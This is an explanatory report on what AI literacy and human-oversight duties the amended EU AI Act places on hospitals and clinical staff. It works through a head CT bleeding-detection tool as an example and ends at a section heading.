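# AI literacy for clinical staff under the EU AI Act: what to teach, when to override, and how to train with scenarios

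## Background: clinical AI and the people who answer for it

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people use AI in an informed way and recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The current wording is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. The Act covers AI in every sector and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires hospitals to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, but does not specify what a nurse or a radiologist should learn. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, so older guidance may be out of date.

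Clinical AI is already common in Europe, though nobody knows exactly how common. NDTV reported that 74% of EU countries use AI-assisted diagnostics and 63% use chatbots to support patients, citing WHO/Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026), which draws on a survey of governments' readiness. These figures don't show how many hospitals in each country use the tools. The European Commission's *Study on the deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025), by the consultancies PwC EU Services and Open Evidence, found no complete database of AI in clinical use and described uptake as slow. Supply is easier to count, and *Guiding AI in radiology*, a statement for the European Society of Radiology by Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), reports that over 200 AI applications are certified for medical imaging in Europe.

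### What a clinician gets from the software

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. In hospitals, these outputs take a few familiar forms.

A flag is a mark or alert on an image, for example a box around a suspicious area on a mammogram. A risk score is a number attached to a patient, such as an estimated chance of developing sepsis in the coming hours. Decision-support software suggests a diagnosis or a treatment. Digital scribes turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, which the clinician corrects and signs. In a reordered work list, the software has moved some cases ahead of others. This is easy to overlook as an AI output because the list looks the same whatever put it in order.

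Most flags are based on a score. The software computes a number for each scan, say between 0 and 1, which rises with the strength of the pattern that its training linked to disease. Someone, usually the developer, has chosen a cut-off called the threshold, and the software flags only scans that score above it. Two scans with almost the same score can therefore appear on the screen with a flag on one and none on the other. A missing flag is also less reassuring than it seems, because the score may have fallen just below the threshold.

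Where the threshold should sit is a choice between two kinds of error, and two terms describe the result:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. A tool with low sensitivity misses many of them.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged. A tool with low specificity raises many false alarms.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the tool then flags more sick patients and more healthy ones. Raising the threshold does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both missed cases and false alarms unless the scores separate sick from healthy patients perfectly.

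A third term, prevalence, is the share of examined patients who have the condition. An emergency department that scans people after head injuries will usually have a higher prevalence of bleeding than a clinic that scans people with long-standing headaches. Even if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, the chance that any one flag is right (its predictive value) differs.

Clinicians often see very little of this. According to the European Commission study, they prefer displays that give probabilities or alert thresholds for a diagnosis, together with confidence scores, none of which a plain coloured mark shows.

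### Provider, deployer and device

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between two parties. The provider, usually the vendor, is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Hospital staff work under the hospital's authority, so when an employed doctor opens a flagged scan, the deployer is the hospital. A doctor in private practice who buys a tool can be the deployer. A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients can be both provider and deployer.

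Much then depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider sets it out in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and sales material, so claims in a brochure help define it. Where the intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease, the software is generally a medical device under a separate law, the Medical Device Regulation. That regulation sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III (highest), and an independent organisation called a notified body normally has to assess devices above class I before sale.

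With the CE mark, a provider declares that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mark under device law concerns clinical safety and performance, while the AI Act adds requirements on matters such as transparency, bias and fundamental rights. Both laws apply, but the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already protects people equally well. A CE mark does not show how well a tool performs in a particular hospital, and the European Commission study lists the lack of protocols for local performance testing among the obstacles to using AI in care.

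The Act also sorts AI systems into risk categories, and the deployer's duties depend largely on the category:

| Category | Legal effect | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | The Act prohibits the practice | Hidden persuasive cues that manipulate how patients take their medicines |
| High risk | Use is legal under strict requirements, including human oversight | Software that supports diagnosis |
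| Limited risk, or transparency risk | People must know that they are dealing with AI | A chatbot that gives general health information |
| Minimal risk | Few or no specific duties | Appointment scheduling |

The duty to support AI literacy runs across these categories, so even a minimal-risk tool does not take a hospital outside it.

### How the purpose decides the category

The first example is a diagnostic imaging tool sold to help radiologists find tumours or fractures. It is a medical device because its purpose is medical. *The AI Act* (2025), a commentary in a radiology journal, explains that whether such a device is high-risk depends on whether device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for most medical software. Kotter and colleagues' statement that products under the Medical Device Regulation are automatically high-risk is therefore slightly too broad. A tool that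 a hospital builds for its own patients may not need that assessment, and the commentary describes the classification of such tools as unclear and calls for guidance from the Commission.

An emergency triage system, which helps staff decide which patients in an emergency department need attention first, qualifies as high-risk by a different route. Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses, names emergency healthcare patient triage, alongside the evaluation of emergency calls and the dispatch of ambulances. This use makes the system high-risk whether or not a notified body has to assess it as a device.

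By contrast, a scribe that drafts notes is not a medical device if its provider gives it no medical purpose, and the commentary generally places such a scribe in the minimal-risk category. Connecting it to a medical product does not by itself change this. The Omnibus narrowed what the Act counts as a "safety component", and its recitals exclude software intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or convenience. But if the provider adds a feature that proposes a diagnosis from the conversation, the software has a medical purpose and its legal position must be reassessed.

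A tool's legal category is only a rough guide to what can go wrong on a ward. Kotter and colleagues point out that even language models used only to tidy the wording of a radiology report can introduce plausible errors and alter its nuance, which may affect later decisions. A drafted note that omits the "no" from "no known allergies" could do harm whatever the tool's category.

### A worked example: bleeding on head CT scans

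Suppose a hospital buys a tool that looks for signs of bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans (computed tomography, which builds cross-sectional pictures from X-rays). The tool scores each scan, and when a score passes the threshold, it marks the scan as suspected bleeding and moves it up the radiologists' reading list. Tools of this type exist. The executive summary of the European Commission study cites 2020 work by O'Neill and colleagues, in which using AI to reorder the list shortened the turnaround time for head CT scans with bleeding.

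The tool flags scans and reorders the queue, and its two kinds of error can harm different patients. If it misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place and may even fall back as flagged scans move ahead of it. If it flags a healthy patient, someone else's scan waits longer, and that person may have an urgent problem that the tool was never designed to find.

Since the tool supports diagnosis, the device route would normally make it high-risk. It is less certain whether it also counts as an emergency triage system under Annex III. Kotter and colleagues want imaging triage tools classed as high-risk, partly because a reordered list can favour some groups of patients over others, and they asked for clarification on how these tools relate to the Annex III entry. The answer could also affect when the high-risk duties apply, because the Omnibus postponed them by 12 months for AI in regulated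 products and by 16 months for Annex III uses, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Many people handle the tool or its results. The first is the radiographer, who operates the scanner. If the patient moves during the scan or the wrong scanning protocol is used, the software can receive an image unlike those its provider intended it for. The radiologist then opens the reordered list, reads the scan and signs the report, with the AI mark visible or a click away.

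The emergency physician ordered the scan and is waiting for an answer. If the hospital also shows the mark in the emergency department, the physician may see it before a radiologist has read the images. The European Commission study suggests that emergency staff may be keener than radiologists to use AI for decisions, and gives the example of discharging patients based on an AI evaluation before a radiologist has reviewed the scan. In this hospital, that would mean treating the absence of a mark as an all-clear, which the tool does not provide.

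The nurse may have the best evidence that the software is wrong, even without access to it. If a patient becomes drowsy or starts vomiting while the scan sits unflagged in the queue, someone needs to telephone the radiologist.

IT staff connect the tool to the scanner and the image archive, install updates and keep its records. The commentary adds medical physicists to this group to check the quality of the input data. Management chooses the product, pays for it, and decides who has the authority to disregard or stop it. None of these people needs the same training as the radiologist, but a mistake by any of them can affect the patient.

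### Why training is in question

Dennstädt and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot effectively oversee, interpret or override an AI system without understanding its capabilities, limits and potential for error. They also cite a figure now commonly used as evidence on hospitals' readiness, that only 26% of hospital representatives feel prepared for the Act's obligations.

The figure comes from the European Commission study, where it appears as 26% in the main text and 23% in an annex. Both percentages refer to 6 out of 25 respondents, which is 24%. The researchers contacted 307 hospital representatives and associations. Of these, 35 replied, including four from outside the EU, and only 25 answered this question. The survey opened in June 2024, before the Act entered into force and two years before the Omnibus changed it. The sample is too small to represent Europe's hospitals, and the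 respondents were mostly people who run hospitals or speak for them, so their replies are a poor measure of what a night-shift radiographer knows.

In the same survey, 16 out of 34 AI developers felt prepared, about twice the share among hospitals. Hospital representatives worried about the cost of compliance, recruiting skilled people and having to invest in training. Fifteen out of 26 hospital representatives called low digital health literacy among healthcare providers and the public a significant challenge, as did 20 out of 47 healthcare professionals. Half of the hospital representatives reported training programmes for their staff. Healthcare professionals asked for short, accessible courses that would fit into their schedules.

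Of the 70 patients and patient associations that replied, 41 were concerned about a lack of competence among healthcare professionals, and the same number were concerned about over-reliance on technology and missing human oversight. At a workshop for the study, a hospital representative from Israel said that some clinicians with limited AI literacy fear the tools and avoid them, while others rely on them too heavily.

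## The duty to support AI literacy

The literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, well before the main duties for high-risk systems, and its wording has changed once. The 2024 text, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", though only "to their best extent". Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The consolidated law, available in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, now adds that the obligation does not require anyone "to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

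| | 2024 wording | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation must do | Take measures to ensure literacy | Take measures to support its development |
| How hard it must try | "To their best extent" | No stated standard |
| What level people must reach | "A sufficient level" | No guaranteed level for any individual |
| Whose literacy counts | Staff, and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same people |
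| What the organisation must consider | People's background, the setting, and those on whom it uses the AI | The same factors |
| What public bodies must supply | Nothing in Article 4 itself | Support, practical examples and recommendations |

The amendment removed "to their best extent" as well as the "sufficient level". "To their best extent" softened the word "ensure" by excusing an organisation that had done all it could, but it also required a best effort. The new text specifies no degree of effort, so a hospital and a regulator could disagree about how much support is enough. Palmieri, Declerck and colleagues (2026) had already complained in *AI literacy in healthcare organisations*, published a few weeks before the amendment, that neither of the old phrases came with a benchmark.

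The amendment changed what organisations must do but kept the definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56). Recital 20, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the aim as giving people "the necessary notions" to make informed decisions about AI. Recitals help to interpret the law but create no duties of their own.

### Who has the duty, and whose literacy counts

Article 4 binds providers and deployers separately. A vendor has to support the AI literacy of the engineers who install its head CT tool, and the hospital has to support the AI literacy of the people who work with the tool. A good training programme at the vendor doesn't fulfil the hospital's duty. The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to some free and open-source systems outside the high-risk and transparency categories. The research exclusion no longer covers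 a tool once staff begin to use it for patient care.

The duty covers staff and "other persons" who deal with the operation and use of AI on the organisation's behalf. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025, explains that "staff" means anyone in the organisation who deals directly with an AI system, and "other persons" means people broadly under the organisation's remit who are not employees, such as contractors and service providers. In a hospital, "other persons" include agency nurses and radiologists from an outside company who read scans at night. The Commission considered that contractors need the same skills as employees doing the same task. Whether the contract should require proof of those skills depends on the system and its risk.

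Some people who fall under the duty may not know it. Palmieri and colleagues point out that administrative software for bed allocation or workforce planning can contain AI without its users knowing. A hospital therefore needs a list of its AI systems and their users before it can decide whom to train.

Palmieri and colleagues would also include procurement officers, department heads and board members. The practical case is good, since these people choose the tools and can stop their use. The legal case is weaker for a board member who never uses a system, because Article 4 refers to operation and use. For a procurement officer who tests a product before purchase, the legal case is somewhere in between.

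The duty does not cover patients, although the definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons". Article 4 requires the hospital only to consider them when it trains its staff. Palmieri and colleagues place even patients who operate an AI device themselves, such as an insulin pump at home, outside Article 4's direct scope. However, they argue that a hospital that prescribes such a device should take reasonable steps to make sure the patient can use it.

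### What the hospital must take into account

The measures have to take into account staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training. A radiologist who has used imaging AI for five years has different experience from a newly qualified nurse. Seniority is a poor guide to what someone knows about AI, since a consultant may be new to it and a junior doctor may have studied it.

They also have to reflect the context of use. The head CT tool may be used by day in a radiology department with three specialists on duty, while at night the emergency physician may see its mark with no radiologist in the building. Staff can make different mistakes with the same software in these two settings.

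The last factor is the people the hospital uses the system on. Staff who scan children need to know if the developer tested the tool mainly on adults. Staff on a ward for older patients also need to know that these patients' scans often show other changes that could confuse the software.

Article 4 is also a minimum for workers' rights. Under Article 2(11), Member States may keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and may allow collective agreements that do the same. Hospital staff in one country could therefore have a stronger claim to training than staff in another.

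### What public bodies must now supply

The 2024 version of Article 4 made organisations alone responsible for AI literacy. The new version requires the Commission and the Member States to support organisations' efforts, especially those of smaller enterprises. The Commission must use the Act's single information platform to publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the Member States are represented, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives and take account of European competence frameworks.

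The European Commission opened the platform in October 2025, as announced in *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). It is much less clear whether examples written for the amended duty have appeared there. The Commission does have an older repository of more than 40 literacy initiatives from companies and public bodies, collected in two surveys between December 2024 and June 2025, so they all address the earlier, stricter wording. Copying one of them does not create a presumption of compliance, and the Commission neither endorses nor evaluates them. Palmieri and colleagues found no example from a healthcare organisation in the repository.

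The Board does not seem to have issued its recommendations yet. On 17 September 2026 it discussed enforcement, the next steps in applying the Act and a cybersecurity plan, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). Member States presented their work on literacy when the Board met again on 18 November, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists no adopted recommendations on the subject. The Board expects to meet next in early March.

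The day after the Board met, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved conclusions on AI skills for citizens at all stages of life (Council of the EU, *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI*, 2026). These conclusions are not the recommendations that Article 4 requires.

The forthcoming recommendations may not be very specific to hospitals. Recital 8 of the Omnibus gives two frameworks as examples, DigComp, which covers citizens' digital skills, and one for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools, but neither was written for clinical staff.

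### Why the wording changed

The Commission originally proposed, in November 2025, to remove organisations' direct duty and have the Commission and the Member States encourage them to train people instead. In its December slides for national delegations, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission defended the change by calling the old duty vaguely formulated "and yet subject to possible fines". It said existing literacy programmes would not suffer, because organisations would still be encouraged to run them.

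The first point is fair, since it is hard to comply with an undefined standard. The second is optimistic. A hospital short of staff can postpone training that the Commission only encourages, and training is expensive because someone has to cover the shift.

Parliament disagreed with the removal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the surviving duty to Parliament's position of March 2026, which rejected the Commission's version. Parliament wanted to keep the obligation but make it proportionate to the activity, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text is a compromise in which organisations keep a binding duty, weakened to one of support, and the public bodies gain duties too. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the law on 7 May 2026 and completed its adoption over the next two months.

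In Recital 8, the European Union's legislators reasoned that a stringent duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. They also wrote that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and potential sanctions.

The recital refers to stakeholders' experience and data but gives no figures. Its reasoning is mostly about small firms, yet the softer wording applies equally to a university hospital with thousands of employees and a training department. Legislators could have relaxed the duty only for small organisations.

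### What survives of the Commission's questions and answers

The Commission's questions and answers of May 2025 are the most detailed official account of what an organisation should do. They are guidance, and the Commission wrote them for the old wording. As a minimum, it expected an organisation to:

- give its people a general understanding of AI, including which systems the organisation uses and what dangers they bring
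- establish whether it is a provider or a deployer
- consider the risk of each system and what employees need to know to deal with it
- build its literacy measures on that analysis, with allowance for differences between people and settings.

According to the Commission's answers, an organisation needs no certificate and can keep an internal record of its training and other guidance. It does not have to measure what employees know, appoint an AI officer or set up a governance board. The Commission set no special requirements for healthcare, but it expected training to reflect the sector and the purpose of the system.

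The Commission wrote that, in many cases, relying on a system's instructions for use or asking staff to read them "might be ineffective and insufficient". In the same answer, it pointed to Article 26, which has separate requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems. It also said that even employees who only use ChatGPT to translate text should know about its specific risks, such as hallucination, which is fluent but made-up output. This applies to a ward clerk who translates a discharge leaflet with a chatbot.

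The Commission updated the document on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect, according to the references in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface. Hospitals should work from the updated version, but they can also check much of the 2025 advice against the new law by seeing whether the wording it relied on is still there.

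The advice on contractors still applies because the phrase about other persons is unchanged. The advice to tailor training to people and settings also still applies. The answer that employers need not measure knowledge now has firmer support from the sentence about not guaranteeing any individual's level of AI literacy. There is no longer a basis for telling an organisation that its staff must reach a sufficient level.

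The warning about instructions for use also still applies, but for a slightly different reason. In 2025 one could argue that reading a manual would leave staff below the required level. The better argument now is that a manual is the same for every reader, while Article 4 requires the hospital to take account of what staff know and where they work.

Records have become more important, even though neither version of Article 4 mentions them. When the law required a sufficient level of AI literacy, a hospital could in principle have defended itself by showing that its staff were competent. Now that the law requires measures, the natural defence is to show what the measures were and why the hospital chose them. An attendance list shows only what the measures were. A short, dated note that connects each staff group to the systems it uses, the risks and the training would also show why the hospital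 chose them.

### Who enforces the duty, and whether there is a fine

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4. Each country names its own, and they check whether products on the market comply with EU law. The Commission's AI Office does not enforce the article. The national authorities were due to start supervising the duty on 2 August 2026, six days after the softer wording took effect, so they never supervised the stricter version while it was in force. Some countries are still setting up their systems. At the Board's meeting in November 2026, Member States gave presentations on the appointment of authorities, among other topics.

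Whether a breach of the literacy duty can lead to a fine depends on the country and on how one reads Article 99. That article sets EU-wide maximum fines for particular breaches, such as using a prohibited system or failing in the deployer's duties for high-risk AI. The list in the 2024 Act does not include Article 4, so one can reasonably say that the Act itself sets no fine for poor literacy. But Article 99 also requires Member States to lay down penalties for infringements of the Act more generally. These penalties can include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

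The Commission relied on this second route when it wrote in its questions and answers that national authorities could impose penalties under national law for infringing Article 4. It also assumed in its December 2025 slides that fines were possible. So although the EU-wide list includes no fine for Article 4, a given country's law may provide for one.

In the Netherlands, for example, the draft law that designates the authorities and sets the sanctions was open for public consultation until 1 June 2026, according to SAIG (2026), a website that follows the Act's progress. Public hospitals have a further reason to check their national law, because Article 99 lets each Member State decide how far fines can apply to public bodies.

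Any penalty must be proportionate. The factors the Commission listed include the nature and gravity of the breach and whether it was intentional or negligent. The Commission considered a sanction more likely where there is proof that an incident happened because people lacked training or guidance. An authority is therefore most likely to ask about a hospital's programme after a patient comes to harm.

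A patient could also sue. The Commission described a case in which someone claims damages for harm they blame on an organisation's failure to comply with Article 4. It made clear that the Act itself creates no right to compensation, so the claim would have to rest on national law, such as negligence law. The training records could then matter as evidence of what the hospital did or failed to do, even in a country with no fine.

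### Does a duty of effort invite box-ticking?

One objection to the new wording is that it leaves authorities little to check beyond whether some measure exists, since no individual has to reach a particular level and nobody has to measure knowledge. The cheapest measure is a generic online course that logs completion automatically. A hospital with a tight budget has good reason to buy it, and staff who click through it have little reason to concentrate. Palmieri and colleagues warned, even under the earlier, stricter wording, that compliance could become symbolic unless training took account of people's roles.

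Interface replies that the amendment puts the organisation's choices at the centre. Its brief argues that measures still have to be proportionate to the systems, roles and circumstances, and that an organisation needs a reasoned basis for them. To make this practical, it proposes three cumulative tiers, and a person's tier follows from their role:

| Tier | Who it is for | What the organisation records |
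|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everyone within the organisation's remit, including contractors | Awareness training or an equivalent measure |
| L1 | People whose job requires them to use AI systems | Training on each system, with a written rationale that links it to roles and risks |
| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | An assessment of competence and the oversight assignment, reviewed at least yearly or when the system changes |

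These tiers are a proposal, and the upper ones go beyond Article 4. L2, for instance, includes a competence assessment, but Article 4 does not require anyone to measure knowledge. Interface ties L2 to the Act's separate rules on human oversight. It also opposes introducing a certificate for AI literacy at this stage, arguing that one could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses.

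The reply is the better reading of the law. The list of things to take into account is part of the binding text, and the sentence about individuals does not cancel it. That sentence protects a hospital whose suitable training fails to reach a particular nurse, but not one that never considered what nurses need.

The criticism is more convincing as a prediction of what hospitals will do. An authority with few inspectors may never ask for the reasoning behind a programme, and many hospitals will know this. The new wording also makes a weak programme harder to challenge, because an authority can no longer conclude that a hospital broke the law just because its staff are poorly informed.

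### The one-hour video

Suppose the hospital with the head CT tool shows every employee the same one-hour video. The video explains what AI is, describes bias and hallucination, and summarises the AI Act. The hospital records who watches to the end.

On the minimal reading, the hospital has met its duty because it took a measure that supports literacy and has a log to prove it. Even if a physician remembers nothing a week later, the hospital isn't responsible under Article 4 for that physician's level of literacy.

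A general video does not suit everyone involved. A porter who uses no AI falls outside the duty, so an hour of training goes beyond what Article 4 requires. An appointments clerk may need little more than the video, provided it mentions the scheduling software. The emergency physician needs to know that a scan the tool has not flagged may still show bleeding, and the radiologist needs to know what kinds of bleeding the tool tends to miss, but a general video will include neither. Article 4 also covers the outside radiologists who read scans at night, but they never see the video because they are not employees.

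The hospital has therefore left out some people whom the law includes and given the rest identical training, regardless of their knowledge or the setting. That probably falls short of Article 4 as worded. Excluding the night-time radiologists is the clearest failure, because identifying it doesn't require judging how much training is enough. It is much less certain that an authority would act on it before something went wrong.

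The hospital can fix this fairly easily. It can keep the video as a common starting point and add a short session on the head CT tool for each group that handles its results, including the contractors. It should also record why each group gets the training it does. If a physician later sends home a patient with a missed bleed, that record and the session for emergency staff will be far more useful to the hospital than a log showing that the physician watched an hour-long video about AI.

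In a small private practice where four doctors use the same digital scribe on similar patients, a single video could be enough, as long as it covered the mistakes this scribe makes and allowed for what the doctors already knew about it.

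## Human oversight as a legal duty

People who oversee a high-risk AI system need more than general AI literacy. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires the hospital to assign human oversight to people who "have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The rule that a hospital need not guarantee any individual's literacy applies only to Article 4, so a hospital could not rely on it if the person assigned to oversee a high-risk tool was unable to oversee it.

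The two duties also apply to different people. Literacy measures must reach everyone who works with AI on the hospital's behalf, while the oversight rules cover only those to whom the hospital assigns the task. For the head CT tool, the radiologist on duty is the obvious choice. The emergency physician who sees the mark needs AI literacy but doesn't oversee the tool unless the hospital assigns them that role. If emergency physicians act on marks at night before a radiologist has read the scan, the hospital needs to decide who oversees the tool then.

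Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some oversight measures are built into the software, such as a control that hides the mark on a scan. The provider identifies others for the hospital to carry out, such as having a radiologist read every unmarked scan within a set time.

### Five abilities, applied to a head CT scan

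*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording of both articles. Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. Before using the head CT tool, the radiologist finds out which kinds of bleeding it detects poorly and which patients the provider tested it on. During a shift, the radiologist watches for unusual patterns and reports them. For example, if the tool has marked nothing since midnight on a busy night, or has marked every scan from one machine, the connection or the images may be faulty.

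Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. The radiologist searches a scan the software left unmarked as thoroughly as one read without software, even at the end of a long list. The law requires only awareness of the bias, which is much easier to achieve than resistance to it.

Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly, using any aids the system offers. The radiologist takes a mark to mean that the score was above the threshold, and no mark to mean that it was below. If the software can show which area raised the score, the radiologist looks there and may find a harmless calcification, which also appears bright on CT.

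Under point (d), the overseer can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, the radiologist can report no bleeding on a scan the tool marked, or report a bleed it missed. Point (d) also applies to the order of the queue, so when a nurse rings about a drowsy patient whose scan is unmarked, the radiologist can open that scan next.

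Finally, point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or stopping it, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This matters when a faulty update disrupts the whole list and correcting individual scans is not enough. Here, a safe state would be the list in the order it would have had without the software, with no scan missing. A stop button that froze the queue would create a new danger. If only IT staff can switch the tool off, the radiologist needs the number of someone who will answer at any hour.

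The Act does not require a second person to confirm the radiologist's decision. The two-person check in Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database.

### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) uses the word "assign", so the hospital has to choose its overseers rather than assume that whoever is logged in is doing the job.

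The Act does not define "competence", but the abilities in Article 14(4) are a reasonable guide. The overseer of this tool needs to understand both head CTs and the software's output. A radiologist who reads head CTs every day may still misunderstand what a missing mark means, and a software specialist who understands the marks may be unable to tell a bleed from a calcification.

Article 26(2) requires training as well as competence, so a medical qualification alone is unlikely to be enough. The overseer needs training on the particular system. The competence requirement also gives Interface's proposal to assess the people who oversee high-risk systems a firmer legal basis than Article 4 does.

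"Authority" is permission to act on one's own judgement. If a trainee radiologist needs a consultant's approval to depart from the tool's output, and no consultant is available at night, the trainee lacks authority when it is most needed. The hospital can either give the trainee that authority or assign oversight to an on-call consultant. For outside radiologists who read scans at night, the contract should state that they may disregard the mark and whom they must call to have the tool stopped.

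"Support" is the vaguest of the four words and probably the most expensive to provide. It plausibly includes time to read the scan properly, a colleague to ask, technical help and managers who accept that checking takes time. If a hospital buys the tool to read more scans per hour and then sets targets that radiologists can meet only by accepting the tool's marks, it takes away the time that oversight requires.

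Article 26(3) leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. An authority would therefore struggle to object to a rota simply because it has few staff, but it could still ask how the radiologist on that rota was supposed to carry out the oversight that Article 14 describes.

### What else the hospital must do

Article 26 gives the deployer several other duties, and most of them depend on staff noticing something and telling someone.

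| Duty | What it means for the head CT tool |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | If the provider intended the tool only to prioritise reading, staff do not discharge patients because a mark is missing |
| Check the input data the hospital controls | The radiographer uses a scanning protocol that suits the tool |
| Monitor the system | Someone compares the marks with the signed reports and, where relevant, informs the provider |
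| Suspend use if the system may present a risk | The hospital stops using the tool and informs the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority |
| Report serious incidents | The hospital immediately informs the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
| Keep the logs | The hospital stores the automatic records for at least six months, if it controls them |
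| Inform workers | Management tells affected staff and their representatives before the tool goes into use |

A hospital must suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, whether or not a patient has been harmed. A radiologist's complaint about a series of missed bleeds could be such a reason, so the hospital needs a way for these complaints to reach someone who can stop the tool.

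Serious incidents include malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to a person's death or serious harm to their health. If the tool wrongly places a bleeding patient low in the queue and the delay causes lasting damage, the event may well qualify, even if a radiologist later reads the scan correctly.

If the provider holds the logs, for example because the tool runs on its servers, Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum. Six months is short for a hospital, since a patient may complain much later. The contract should settle who keeps the records and for how long, within the limits of data protection law.

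### Does a medical device need a fundamental rights impact assessment?

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 applies only to high-risk systems referred to in Article 6(2), which are those listed in Annex III. Some guidance for hospitals incorrectly describes it as a duty for every high-risk system. A diagnostic device that is high-risk only because a notified body must assess it falls under Article 6(1), so it needs no assessment under Article 27.

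An emergency triage system needs a fundamental rights impact assessment if the deployer is a public-law body or a private organisation that provides public services. Before first use, the hospital describes how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. The hospital also describes the human oversight measures and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The Omnibus lets the hospital refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two assessments overlap. Data protection law may also require a data protection impact assessment for a diagnostic device.

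The legal status of the head CT tool depends on whether it counts as an emergency patient triage system under Annex III, which remains unsettled. If it does, the hospital also has to tell patients that it uses the tool to help make decisions about them. A hospital that is a public authority must also register its use of the tool and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database.

### When the duties begin

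Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's legislators explained in Recital 2 of the Omnibus that technical standards and national assessment structures were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

| Why the system is high-risk | Hospital example | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III lists the use | Emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
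| It is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs third-party assessment | Diagnostic imaging software | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament had proposed both of the current dates in March 2026. *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, by the Portuguese institute IPN, summarises Parliament's amendments and notes that the Annex III group may include some medical devices. A hospital that is unsure whether an imaging triage tool belongs to that group would do well to plan for December 2027.

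### Tools the hospital already owns

Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), as adopted in 2024, the Act applies to the providers and deployers of a high-risk system that reached the market before 2 August 2026 only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Most high-risk duties were due to begin on the same day. The Commission's Omnibus proposal tied the cut-off to the postponed starting dates instead. Hospitals should confirm the final wording in the consolidated Act, because it determines whether the transitional rule covers systems that reached the market after 2 August 2026 but before the new dates.

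A head CT tool that the hospital installed in 2025 predates the cut-off in either version, so Articles 14 and 26 will not automatically apply to it in August 2028. They will apply if the provider later makes a significant change to the tool's design. Under Recital 177, this is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An update that adds skull fracture detection would probably qualify, while a correction to the size of the on-screen mark would not. The hospital can't easily judge updates that fall between these examples, so it should ask the provider to state in writing whether each major update qualifies.

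Under the 2024 text, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, by which they must comply even if the design never changes. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on its legal form and on national law. A private clinic, however, could keep using the same unchanged tool indefinitely without these duties.

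The rule spares hospitals from replacing working equipment immediately, but it means that in 2029 a radiologist could have two AI tools on the same screen and be legally entitled to support in overseeing only the newer one. Training overseers for both tools would be simpler, and it would be better for patients because the older tool's age doesn't make it safer.

### The dispute over Section A and Section B

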